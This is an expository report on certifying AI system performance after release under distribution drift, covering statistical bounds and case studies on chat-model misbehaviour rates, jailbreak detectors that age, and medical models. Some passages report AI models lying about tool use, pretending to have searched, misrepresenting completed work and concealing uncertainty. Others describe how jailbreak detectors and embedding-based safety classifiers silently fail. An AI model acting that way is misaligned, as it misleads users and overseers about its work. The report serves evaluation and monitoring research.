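# Certifying How an AI System Will Perform After Release When Conditions Drift

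## Why an evaluation result goes out of date

To evaluate an AI system, a tester gives it a set of inputs, scores the outputs and reports a number, such as the share of conversations in which a chat assistant gave an answer that its developer disallows. Developers use these numbers to decide whether to release a system, and regulators and customers use them to decide whether to rely on it. All of them need to know how the system will behave in the weeks and months after the test, as its users, tasks, tools and attackers change. Such change is called drift, and it can occur in the inputs a system receives, in what counts as a right answer, or in the system and its surroundings. Certifying a system under drift means making a claim about how it will perform in that later period, with a stated probability and assumptions.

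Suppose a company tests a chat assistant in January and passes it if no more than 0.3% of conversations contain a disallowed answer. The assistant gives one in 0.1% of conversations about work and 0.5% of conversations about personal matters. In January, 34% of conversations are personal, so the overall rate is 0.24% and the assistant passes. The company's customers still rely on that result in June. The model has not changed, but 60% of conversations are now personal, which raises the overall rate to 0.34%. The assistant would fail if the company repeated the test on current conversations.

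The failure rates here are invented, but the shift in topics is real. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which uses WildChat, a public collection of chats, found that one topic group grew from 34% of Australian conversations in January 2025 to 46% in April and 60% in June. The paper's interpretation is that people were turning to ChatGPT for conversational, reflective and personal matters as well as practical tasks.

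A little notation makes the problem exact. Let $f$ be the system, $z$ a single conversation, and $\ell(f,z)$ the loss on that conversation: 1 if the assistant gives a disallowed answer, 0 if it does not. Let $P_t$ be the distribution of conversations at time $t$. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, measure the quality of a fixed system at time $t$ by its expected loss under the distribution of that time:

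$$L_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_t}\, \ell(f,z)$$

When the loss is either 0 or 1, $L_t(f)$ is the failure rate at time $t$. The January tester draws conversations from $P_{\text{Jan}}$ and averages their losses to estimate $L_{\text{Jan}}(f)$. A bigger January test gives a better estimate, but it still contains no samples from $P_{\text{June}}$.

Scoring a model on data held back from training, the standard precaution in machine learning, does not help, because the held-back data usually come from the same period as the training data. *Drift Happens* (2026) warns that such scores can look strong even as the model fails on future data. It proposes a grid of scores instead, with one row for each training cutoff and one column for each evaluation period. The usual test score is a single cell on the diagonal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the same point about medical devices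 that use AI in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which says that retrospective tests and static benchmarks may give a baseline but "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments."

An evaluation-time claim describes how the system performed on the test data when it was tested, while a deployment-time claim describes how it will perform over a named period after release. People routinely mistake one for the other, and often nobody is collecting the evidence that would correct them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

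### What changes after the test

The simplest case is a change in inputs that statisticians call covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input does not. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared its alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but total alerts also rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts. The episode shows that an alert rate a hospital had used to plan its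 staffing can double in a few weeks. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it does not establish that the model was wrong more often.

The right answer to the same question can also change, which is known as concept drift. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, note that a widely used 2023 test set still gives China as the most populous country, although it is now India. A model therefore loses a point for current knowledge and gains one for stale knowledge. Safety metrics are also affected. When a developer revises its content policy, it changes which answers count as disallowed, so a failure rate measured before the change refers to a rule that no longer applies.

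The system itself can also change after it is evaluated. Users interact with a model plus a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text), tools, retrieval sources, filters and default settings, and the operator can change any of these additions without retraining the model. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI developer Anthropic, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a caching bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of its replies. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) saw no change. The system prompt line had gone through several weeks of internal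 testing with no regressions, but one evaluation in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic published an account of what had happened. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not disclose. The paper examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found none that let outsiders confirm that the model now answering is the one in the published evaluation. A model's name can also stay the same when the model changes. Customers of the Chinese developer DeepSeek call a model by the name "deepseek-chat", which covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Because the model can change, $f$ in the notation above also needs a time subscript.

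An evaluation result can go out of date because attackers adapt. Testers in January might try every known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules) and find that the assistant resists them all. In March someone might post a new one that works, and within days it could make up a noticeable part of the traffic. A low failure rate on old attacks is weak evidence about new ones, because attackers look for inputs on which this particular system fails. New jailbreaks can also lead the provider to change the model that was tested. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the reasons why a provider may modify a model already in service.

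Ordinary users also change their behavior in response to the system. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026 and found that people raised more sensitive topics over time, including health and mental health, and disclosed more kinds of personal data. The paper attributes this to growing trust and reliance. That seems plausible, though a comparison over time cannot easily separate the effect of trust from that of better models or changing public habits. In the workplace, *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that requests to refine a piece of content rose from under 22% of use to 28.5% in Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat over 114 days in 2025, as people moved away from using it for search.

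The behaviour of attackers and users is harder to account for in a forecast than a pandemic or an election, because it depends on the system being tested. If a new model is better at medical questions, people will ask it more of them, and records from the old model will understate how many. Some forecasting methods explicitly assume that the system's actions don't affect how its environment changes.

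### The five parts of a claim about the future

Nobody could ever show that the claim "the model is safe" had failed. A deployment-time claim needs a metric, a population, a horizon, a threshold and a probability. With all five in place, the company with the chat assistant might write:

> There is at least a 95% probability that, in every one of the 20 weeks from 1 February, our January grader will flag at most 0.3% of English-language consumer chats for a disallowed answer.

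Specifying the grader keeps the metric constant. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where they replayed recent conversations with a new model to predict its failure rates. They froze the grading instructions before checking the predictions, then applied the same instructions to real traffic after release. If a company changes its grader, it can no longer tell whether a change in results comes from the assistant or the grader.

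A rate measured in one group of users may not hold for another. Williams and colleagues studied ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files. They describe their estimates as most representative of the conversations that remained.

Averaging failures over the whole horizon can hide a bad week. An assistant that fails in 0.2% of conversations for nineteen weeks and in 2% for one week has a 20-week average of 0.29%. That meets a 0.3% limit on the average, but the bad week far exceeds a 0.3% limit on each week. Anyone making a claim should state whether the limit applies to the average or to each week.

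The threshold can be a fixed number or a comparison. Dolin and colleagues set a tolerance for how far performance may fall below its level before deployment. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, compare a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) with an old one already known to be safe, and their guarantee is a compact example of the whole form:

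$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_{\text{new}}, k+h) \ge \rho(\pi_{\text{safe}}, k+h)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

$\rho$ is expected performance, $k$ is the latest completed episode (one run of the task), $h$ is how many episodes ahead the guarantee reaches, and $\alpha$ is the chance of error the user will accept. The population is whatever stream of tasks produces the episodes.

The probability has to match the quantity the claim is about. A claim about a weekly share to be measured in May needs a wider range than a claim about the underlying rate, because the measured share also varies by chance. A deployment-time claim becomes a certificate once it also lists its assumptions, and a careful issuer adds the date or event after which it expires.

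### Why past data cannot certify the future

A certificate has to list its assumptions because no amount of data can replace them. Chandak and colleagues argue that if the environment can change arbitrarily, future performance could take any value between the worst and best possible outcomes, regardless of past observations.

Two imaginary worlds are identical up to the end of January, so the company collects the same conversations and measures the same 0.2% failure rate in both. The rate then stays at 0.2% in the first world but rises to 40% in the second, where someone publishes a jailbreak on 1 February. Whatever statistical method the company uses, it must issue the same certificate in both worlds because it has the same data. A certificate with a 0.3% limit would therefore be false in the second world. Ten more years of records would not help, because those could also be the same in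 both worlds. The only certificate that holds in every possible world is that the failure rate will be between 0% and 100%.

Every method therefore gets its guarantee by assuming something about change. One option is to assume that the failure rate moves by at most $\Delta$ from one week to the next. Bounding changes in the environment instead can give a much weaker guarantee. Chandak and colleagues prove that if the environment changes only slightly between episodes, performance changes by a limited amount too, but they concede that the limit is very loose. For example, a task might have rewards between −1 and 1, with each step counting 1% less than the one before, and transition probabilities that shift by at most 0.001 per episode. Their formula then allows performance to move by up to 9.9 per episode on a scale from −100 to 100, so after about twenty episodes it excludes no value on the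 scale. They instead assume that performance itself follows a smooth trend, which rules out sudden jumps.

A forecaster can also assume that seasons repeat, so that this December will resemble the last one, but a product released in the spring has no data from a previous December. Or the forecaster can assume that future traffic will resemble recent traffic, as Williams and colleagues do. They list what would break this assumption: world events, new applications, new third-party tools, seasonal habits, and privacy updates that change which conversations they may sample. They ask readers to treat their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

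### Sampling error and drift

Han and colleagues' analysis shows what such an assumption buys. Suppose the company estimates its failure rate by averaging the last $k$ weeks, and call the average $\hat\mu_{t,k}$. The true rate in the current week is $\mu_t$, and the claim concerns the rate $h$ weeks later, $\mu_{t+h}$. Han and colleagues bound the error for the current week. Carrying the estimate forward adds whatever the rate does between now and then:

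$$|\hat\mu_{t,k} - \mu_{t+h}| \;\le\; \underbrace{\psi}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\max_{j}|\mu_j - \mu_t| + |\mu_{t+h} - \mu_t|}_{\text{drift}}$$

where $j$ runs over the weeks in the average. In words, the error is at most sampling error plus drift, and the drift has one part inside the window of past data and another between the present and the date of the claim. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sampling error is no more than

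$$\psi = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{B}} + \frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{3B}$$

for $B$ conversations in the window and a loss between 0 and 1, with $\sigma^2$ the average variance of the loss. Four times as many conversations cut the main term in half. No number of conversations affects $|\mu_{t+h}-\mu_t|$.

For the chat assistant, the measured rate is 0.2%, with 10,000 conversations graded each week. We assume the rate changes by at most 0.01 percentage points a week. The claim has 95% confidence and extends 20 weeks ahead, to June.

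| Weeks averaged | Sampling error | Drift inside the window | Drift until June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Averaging four weeks is better than averaging one because it reduces sampling error by more than it adds error from drift. Averaging sixteen is worse than either because the older weeks describe a different mix of conversations. Even the best row supports a limit no lower than 0.5% in June, and the company wanted 0.3%. Even if the company could measure the current week's rate exactly by grading an unlimited number of conversations, drift of 0.01 percentage points a week would use up the remaining 0.1 points in ten weeks, so the certificate could last no longer than that.

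Han and colleagues can choose a good window without knowing $\Delta$ in advance because they estimate the present rate and can check the older weeks against present data. For a claim about June, there are no June data to check against, so somebody has to supply $\Delta$. The obvious approach is to base it on past data, but the sepsis alerts show how that can go wrong. For nine weeks, up to and including the week of the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients triggering alerts changed by less than one percentage point from each week to the next. Over the next three weeks, two of the weekly changes were about five percentage points.

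## How quickly deployed systems change after release

The company's June certificate rested on an invented figure for drift, 0.01 percentage points a week. To get a real figure, an issuer needs systems that someone has measured repeatedly after release, and there are few of them. Computing a failure rate requires labels that show which outputs were failures, and Dolin and colleagues point out that in medicine these labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. Researchers also have more reason to publish a decline than stable performance, so the published cases probably overstate how fast a typical system changes.

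### Language models in public use

The most direct evidence about a chat assistant comes from OpenAI. Williams and colleagues graded about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked twenty kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about having used a tool, and reported each as a rate per 100,000 replies.

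For three of the models, they had enough weeks of data to measure how much each rate changed while the same model was in service, and they compared this with the change when one model replaced another. They dropped weeks with less than half the median sample, as well as GPT-5.4, because its data covered only two weeks. Each change is the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller, so doubling and halving both count as a factor of two.

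The median variation in a category's rate over a few weeks within one deployment was larger than the median change when OpenAI replaced the model. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger. The rate for extremist content, for example, rose about eighteenfold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, though from only 0.1 per 100,000.

The median result may reflect changes by OpenAI as well as changes in users, because OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments while each model was in service. Williams and colleagues warn that this confounds the comparison. If the rate of hateful content halved in October, for example, users may have asked for less of it, or OpenAI may have added a sentence to the system prompt that month. The weekly rates would look the same either way. OpenAI's changes could also have held down a rate that would otherwise have risen, in which case the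 weekly figures would understate the drift in users.

How much this matters depends on what the certificate covers. If the operator promises to leave the system prompt alone, the issuer needs the drift from users only, which these data do not give. If the certificate allows for routine prompt changes, the issuer needs the total drift, and the weekly rates are the right figures to use.

Some of the variation is probably chance. The GPT-5 sample contained about 200,000 conversations over fourteen weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a failure that occurs five times in 100,000 replies would turn up less than once in an average week. Its measured rate would jump between zero and positive values even if nothing had changed. The measured rate of fabricated facts, which occur hundreds of times per 100,000 replies, is much less affected by chance.

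Another comparison in the same study comes closer to isolating the effect of changes in traffic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2 in December and January, then conversations from GPT-5.4's own period in March. The model and the test environment were the same both times, so any difference beyond sampling error had to come from the conversations. In the worst category, the two rates differed by a factor of about 2.5, with the midpoints of the samples about ten weeks apart. Changes in users were not the only difference between the samples, because the conversations included earlier replies from two different models.

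A 2.5-fold increase would take the chat assistant from 0.2% to 0.5%, well past its 0.3% limit, in half the time its certificate has to cover. Most categories changed less than that, but an issuer who doesn't know in advance how much theirs will change should not assume a drift of 0.01 points a week.

### Safeguards

Providers often run a separate detector that looks for jailbreak attempts before the model answers. This detector can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data and tested it, unchanged, on the months that followed. Their data run from February to December 2023 and contain 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 ordinary requests. The detector's miss rate, the share of attempts it failed to flag, rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

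If the increase was spread evenly, it was about 0.14 percentage points a week, or fourteen times the drift in the company's example. But the two rates have different denominators, because the miss rate counts only attacks. If attacks were 1% of the assistant's conversations, and every missed attack produced a disallowed answer, the extra misses would add about 0.05 points to the overall failure rate. That is half the gap between 0.2% and the 0.3% limit. If attacks were 2% of conversations, the extra misses would fill the whole gap.

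Weekly retraining prevented most of the decline. Each week, the detector labelled the new prompts itself and learned from those labels, with no human labels after the first month. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests, it missed 0.3% of attempts, compared with 4% without retraining. It did as well as a detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week with human labels for all the earlier data. A certificate that relies on the 0.3% figure must list weekly retraining as an assumption.

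There are reasons to expect worse results in service. Piet and colleagues reconstructed part of the timeline by sampling attacks for each day according to their popularity on a public website, and they assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. The detector also learns from its own labels, so when it fails to recognise an attack, it learns to treat it as an ordinary request. The method therefore works only while attacks change gradually. For entirely new attacks, they built a second monitor, which missed more attacks overall (4.1%, with 1% of ordinary requests wrongly flagged) but caught some that the retrained detector had missed.

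A model update can break a safeguard much faster. Some safety classifiers read an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model uses to represent a text, instead of the text itself. A new version of the language model may produce different numbers for the same text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained such classifiers to recognise toxic comments, then added increasing amounts of noise to the embeddings without retraining the classifiers.

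AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing. With the noise setting below 0.01, the classifiers' AUROC fell by less than 5%. At 0.02, it fell from about 85% to about 50%. Average confidence dropped only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifiers made 72% of their errors with confidence above 0.8. An operator who monitored confidence alone could easily have missed the failure.

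This drift was synthetic, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that real model updates may move embeddings differently. They describe the 0.02 setting as a shift of about one degree, but their formula for Gaussian noise, taken literally, adds an error of that size to each coordinate. Over 896 coordinates, the combined error is $0.02\sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$ times the length of the embedding vector, which turns the vector by about 30 degrees. A classifier's failure is less surprising after a change that large than after a shift of one degree.

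The experiment gives an issuer good reason to retest any such classifier whenever the underlying model changes, even if its results have been stable until then. It doesn't give a rate of change, because nobody measured how far a real update moves the embeddings.

### Older predictive models

Predictive models were in use long before chat assistants, and some have changed very quickly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) evaluated a policy for choosing which promotion to show each visitor to a hotel and entertainment company's website. Its click rate started at 0.1 and fell to near zero about halfway through the data, which covered several days and about 300,000 episodes.

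Theocharous and colleagues estimated these click rates by importance sampling, which gives a logged visit more weight if the policy under evaluation would have been more likely to show the promotion that the visitor saw. The method is noisy, but a test comparing the first 100,000 episodes with the next 60,000 gave $p = 1.6 \times 10^{-33}$, so noise does not explain the fall. A record of several days is too short to distinguish a lasting collapse from a weekly cycle, but a forecast based on the first few hours would have been badly wrong within days.

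A broader early study is Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets, trained each model on one year of data, and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. They measured ageing as a ratio of mean squared errors:

$$E_{\text{rel}}(dT) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0 + dT)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}$$

where $t_0$ is the date of training and $dT$ is the model's age. A ratio of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. The models degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations, even though Vela and colleagues had picked datasets without abrupt changes.

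The 91% is not the probability that a deployed system will get worse, and *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cautions against reading it that way for pathology tools. The choice of data supports this caution. Fifteen of the 32 datasets concern flight delays at different US airports and eleven concern the prices of individual stocks, so the combinations are far from independent. Some models in the study behind the 91% barely aged. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a penalised linear regression stayed accurate throughout. Because the rate of ageing depends on the model as well as the data, an issuer cannot look up a single rate for an industry.

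Medicine has some of the longest records of how deployed systems change. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs to predict which of its primary-care patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated its scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what happened, using 27.8 million observations. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

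That averages one percentage point a year, but the decline was uneven. In the paper's yearly counts, the share was between 18% and 19% for the first three years, then fell to 15.7% and 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018 and associate the decline with the pandemic. But the largest drop came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. Most of the 90 days after the later scores had passed before the pandemic disrupted US hospitals, so something else probably contributed.

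The algorithm ranked patients about as well in the last year as in the first. In both years, the tenth of patients it ranked highest included about 48% of those who were hospitalized or died. But the share of veterans with either outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so a list of fixed length contained more people who had neither.

A model for predicting admissions at a Western Australian hospital also kept ranking patients well after its training period, but the overall level of its predicted probabilities was less reliable. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained the model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in the training period. They also added up the predicted probabilities to forecast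 how many beds the hospital would need. The forecast's daily error averaged 7.4 beds over the six years, and the quarterly figures ranged from 0.5 to 13.1. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, when the state had its first major COVID-19 wave.

Retraining every six months reduced the average error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better. The error still grew over the six years. The researchers attribute this to retraining on all past data, in which a recent change carries little weight.

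*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026), a study of intensive-care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the predicted risks are too high or too low overall, and re-estimating the baseline risk corrects them. In structural drift, the weights on individual predictors are wrong, and correcting them requires refitting the model. In the study, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between a predictor and death differed significantly between eras, but these changes partly offset each other. The model as a whole showed only level drift and ranked patients about as well as before.

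Level drift is the problem for the chat assistant. Its certificate limits a failure rate, which can double while a classifier still ranks risky conversations above safe ones as well as before. A stable AUROC is therefore weak evidence for a claim about that rate.

*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) tested mortality models on Hong Kong patients from 2018. A model trained on 2017 data had an AUROC of 0.878, and one trained on data nine years older had 0.852, a difference of less than 0.03. The best model used data from 2013. This slow ageing is reassuring, but AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk.

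In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured the error rates of Google's algorithm for detecting diabetic eye disease. They took a random sample of 4,537 from the more than 600,000 patients the algorithm had screened in practice. The algorithm detected 97.0% of cases of severe or worse disease and correctly cleared 96.4% of patients without it. They measured its performance only once, so the study shows that the algorithm worked well after release but not whether its performance was stable.

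Other systems performed slightly worse than in validation. For 13 months, *From prediction to practice* (2026) ran a model that predicts missed MRI appointments, without letting staff act on its output. Its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.65 in validation. The mix of appointments and the record-keeping had both changed. Staff had left the most predictive input, the stated reason for the appointment, blank in 13–15% of earlier records but only 5–6% of later ones.

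### Trends, seasons, breaks and growing variance

An issuer cannot determine what to forecast from only two measurements, one at release and one a year later. If Kolla and colleagues had looked only at the first and last years, the veterans' algorithm would have appeared to decline steadily. A trend line is a reasonable forecast when a metric has moved in the same direction over many successive measurements. If the metric was flat and then dropped, a trend line predicts further declines that may have no cause.

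Measuring seasonal effects takes a longer record than most language models have. OpenAI's samples run from August to March, so no calendar month appears twice, and every change of season coincides with a change of model. The GPT-5.2 sample, for example, starts on 11 December and includes the Christmas holidays. If a rate rose that month, nobody could tell from these data whether the holidays or the new model had raised it. However, seasonal inputs do not always produce seasonal errors. Some of Vela and colleagues' weather models had nearly constant error for years despite large seasonal swings in the data.

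Past measurements give no warning of a sudden break. The Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*). The weekly count for two of them fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the text description on a type of scan, so the software that routes images no longer recognised it. In the other, a change in the technical architecture had stopped images from reaching the algorithm. These counts measure whether an algorithm ran, not whether it was accurate, but it is also a safety failure when a safety filter stops running. The sepsis alerts jumped in much the same way. An issuer has to ask what events could cause such a break, and either exclude those events from the certificate or allow for a jump.

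Performance can also become more erratic while its average barely changes. Vela and colleagues found models whose median error stayed low as the gap between their better and worse results widened. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, propose a way to measure instability separately from the average:

$$V = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\big(|A_t - A_{t-1}| + |C_t - C_{t-1}|\big)$$

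Here $A_t$ is the AUROC in period $t$, $C_t$ is the calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies), and $T$ is the number of periods. If calibration is constant, a model whose AUROC alternates between 0.68 and 0.72 has a volatility of 0.04, while one that stays at 0.70 has a volatility of zero, even though their average AUROC is the same.

Rahman and Tabassum tested the measure on credit-risk models with 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. Updating a model only when drift passed a threshold gave lower volatility than retraining it every year and cut retraining-related costs by about 73%, but it modestly reduced AUROC. The saving depends on their assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. When volatility is growing, the historical average may still be a good central forecast, but the range around it has to widen.

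The measured changes below vary too much for any of them to serve as a default value of $\Delta$. The embedding experiment is left out because it had no time span, and the eye-disease study is left out because it had only one measurement.

| System | Source | Metric | Span | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, same model in service | Williams and colleagues | Rates of misbehaviour | 4 to 14 weeks | Median variation larger than between adjacent models |
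| ChatGPT, older and newer conversations | Williams and colleagues | Rates of misbehaviour with GPT-5.4 | About 10 weeks | Up to a factor of 2.5 |
| Jailbreak detector, fixed | Piet and colleagues | Miss rate | 9 months | 0.2% to 5.5% |
| Hotel promotions | Theocharous and colleagues | Estimated click rate | Several days | 0.1 to near zero |
| Veterans' risk algorithm | Kolla and colleagues | Share of flagged patients with the outcome | 4 years | 18.3% to 14.3% |
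| Emergency admissions | Williams, Sinha and colleagues | AUROC | 6 years | 0.860 in training, 0.875 on average afterwards |
| Emergency admissions | Williams, Sinha and colleagues | Daily bed error | 6 years | 0.04 in training, 7.4 on average afterwards |
| Missed MRI appointments | *From prediction to practice* | AUROC | 13 months | 0.65 in validation, 0.61 live |
| Hong Kong intensive care | *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* | AUROC on 2018 patients | 9 extra years of model age | 0.878 to 0.852 |
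| Two Mayo Clinic algorithms | Cook and colleagues | Weekly runs | Sudden | Normal use to zero |

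## How quickly benchmarks and real use diverge

The drift figures so far come from systems that somebody kept measuring after release. Someone certifying a new model usually has only its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading) or its answers to conversations that users held some years ago. These results can differ from performance in real use for two reasons. The test may have been unlike real use from the start, or the gap may have grown because users, tasks and models changed while the test stayed the same.

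Let $B(f)$ be a system's failure rate on the benchmark. The gap between that and its failure rate in use, $L_t(f_t)$, is

$$g_t = L_t(f_t) - B(f_t) = \underbrace{g_0}_{\text{first-day gap}} + \underbrace{(g_t - g_0)}_{\text{growth}}$$

Suppose the chat assistant fails on 0.1% of benchmark conversations, 0.2% of real ones at release and 0.3% of real ones in June. The gap is 0.1 percentage points at release and 0.2 in June. A company that makes its first comparison in June cannot tell how much of the gap appeared after release. This matters because the company can correct for a stable gap by adding it to the benchmark failure rate, while a growing gap limits how long a certificate can last. Measuring growth requires comparisons on at least two dates, and most studies make only one.

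### Replaying conversations from 2023 and 2024

The closest thing to a direct measurement of how stale a chat test becomes uses the original WildChat collection, one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let their chats be released with identifying details removed. Williams and colleagues took a random 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They graded the replies for their usual categories of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic after each model's release.

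The mean error, counting both overestimates and underestimates, was a factor of 2.44 with replays of the older conversations and 1.75 with replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.00014$), but it is modest given how much older the first set of prompts was than the models.

Some predictions are much less accurate than the average suggests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the comparison on five OpenAI models and 19 categories. 95% of the WildChat predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11. If the same spread applied to the chat assistant and its predicted failure rate were 0.2%, the real rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 2.2%, so an issuer could not use the prediction to support a 0.3% limit.

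WildChat was also a weak predictor of which of two models would behave better. Williams and colleagues report that it ranked the two correctly 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company using it to choose between two successive models would pick the worse one more than a third of the time.

Sheahan and Carroll's ranking was much more impressive when they compared models from four developers. They used 10,000 WildChat prompts and left a GPT-5.4 grader to judge what counted as misaligned. Their ranking of 11 models matched published results from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates artificial conversations, on 53 of 55 pairs. This shows that the two tests agree, but nobody outside the other developers can check either ranking against real use of their models, because that traffic is private. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mostly detect common,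 ordinary failures.

The experiment does not show exactly how much of the WildChat error comes from age. People who tried a free chatbot on a public website and agreed to share their chats probably differed from ChatGPT's users from the start, so the increase from 1.75 to 2.44 combines that initial difference with the effect of two to three years of aging. Separating these effects would require comparing WildChat predictions with ChatGPT traffic from 2024 as well. The two effects could have opposite signs and partly cancel.

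Outside evaluators are at a further disadvantage because developers do not normally release a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their grader, the mean error for misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the larger set of models, Sheahan and Carroll found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model believed before it answered.

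### Why age costs little for chat and more for agents

A replay runs old prompts through a current model, so it can reveal bad behaviour that is new to that model, even when the prompts date from 2023. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This behaviour didn't exist when people wrote the WildChat prompts, but Sheahan and Carroll found it in the replays at a rate similar to that in real use.

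The prompts themselves also age slowly as long as people keep asking for the same kinds of thing, even in different proportions. Suppose topic $k$ made up a share $w_k$ of the old conversations and makes up $v_k$ of the new ones, and the model fails at a rate $r_k$ within that topic. Then

$$\sum_k v_k r_k \;\le\; \Big(\max_k \frac{v_k}{w_k}\Big) \sum_k w_k r_k$$

The left side is the current failure rate, and the last sum is the rate on the old mix. Even the large shift towards personal topics in the Australian conversations could multiply the overall failure rate by at most $60/34 \approx 1.8$. The bound assumes that the failure rate within each topic stays the same.

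The bound fails when people start doing something that the old data barely contain, because the ratio $v_k/w_k$ has no upper limit as $w_k$ approaches zero. Agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools, comes close to this case. About 67% of the WildChat conversations in the sample had no more than two user turns, and 3% contained only a greeting. In such conversations, a model has few chances to misreport the result of a tool or to claim that it finished a long job.

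Sheahan and Carroll marked six of their categories as most relevant to agentic tasks: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, using search as a calculator, and concealing uncertainty. They report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others.

The 37-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the mean error of only 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories that include the six. No error on this scale can be below 1, so a 37-fold ratio of ordinary averages would put the mean for the eight at 28 or more. Sheahan and Carroll call the 37-fold figure a raw error, and a raw ratio can become very large when one of the two rates is close to zero, so a few extreme values probably account for much of it. A second score, which allows for sampling noise, was also significantly worse for the agentic categories, so the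 direction of the result is better supported than its size.

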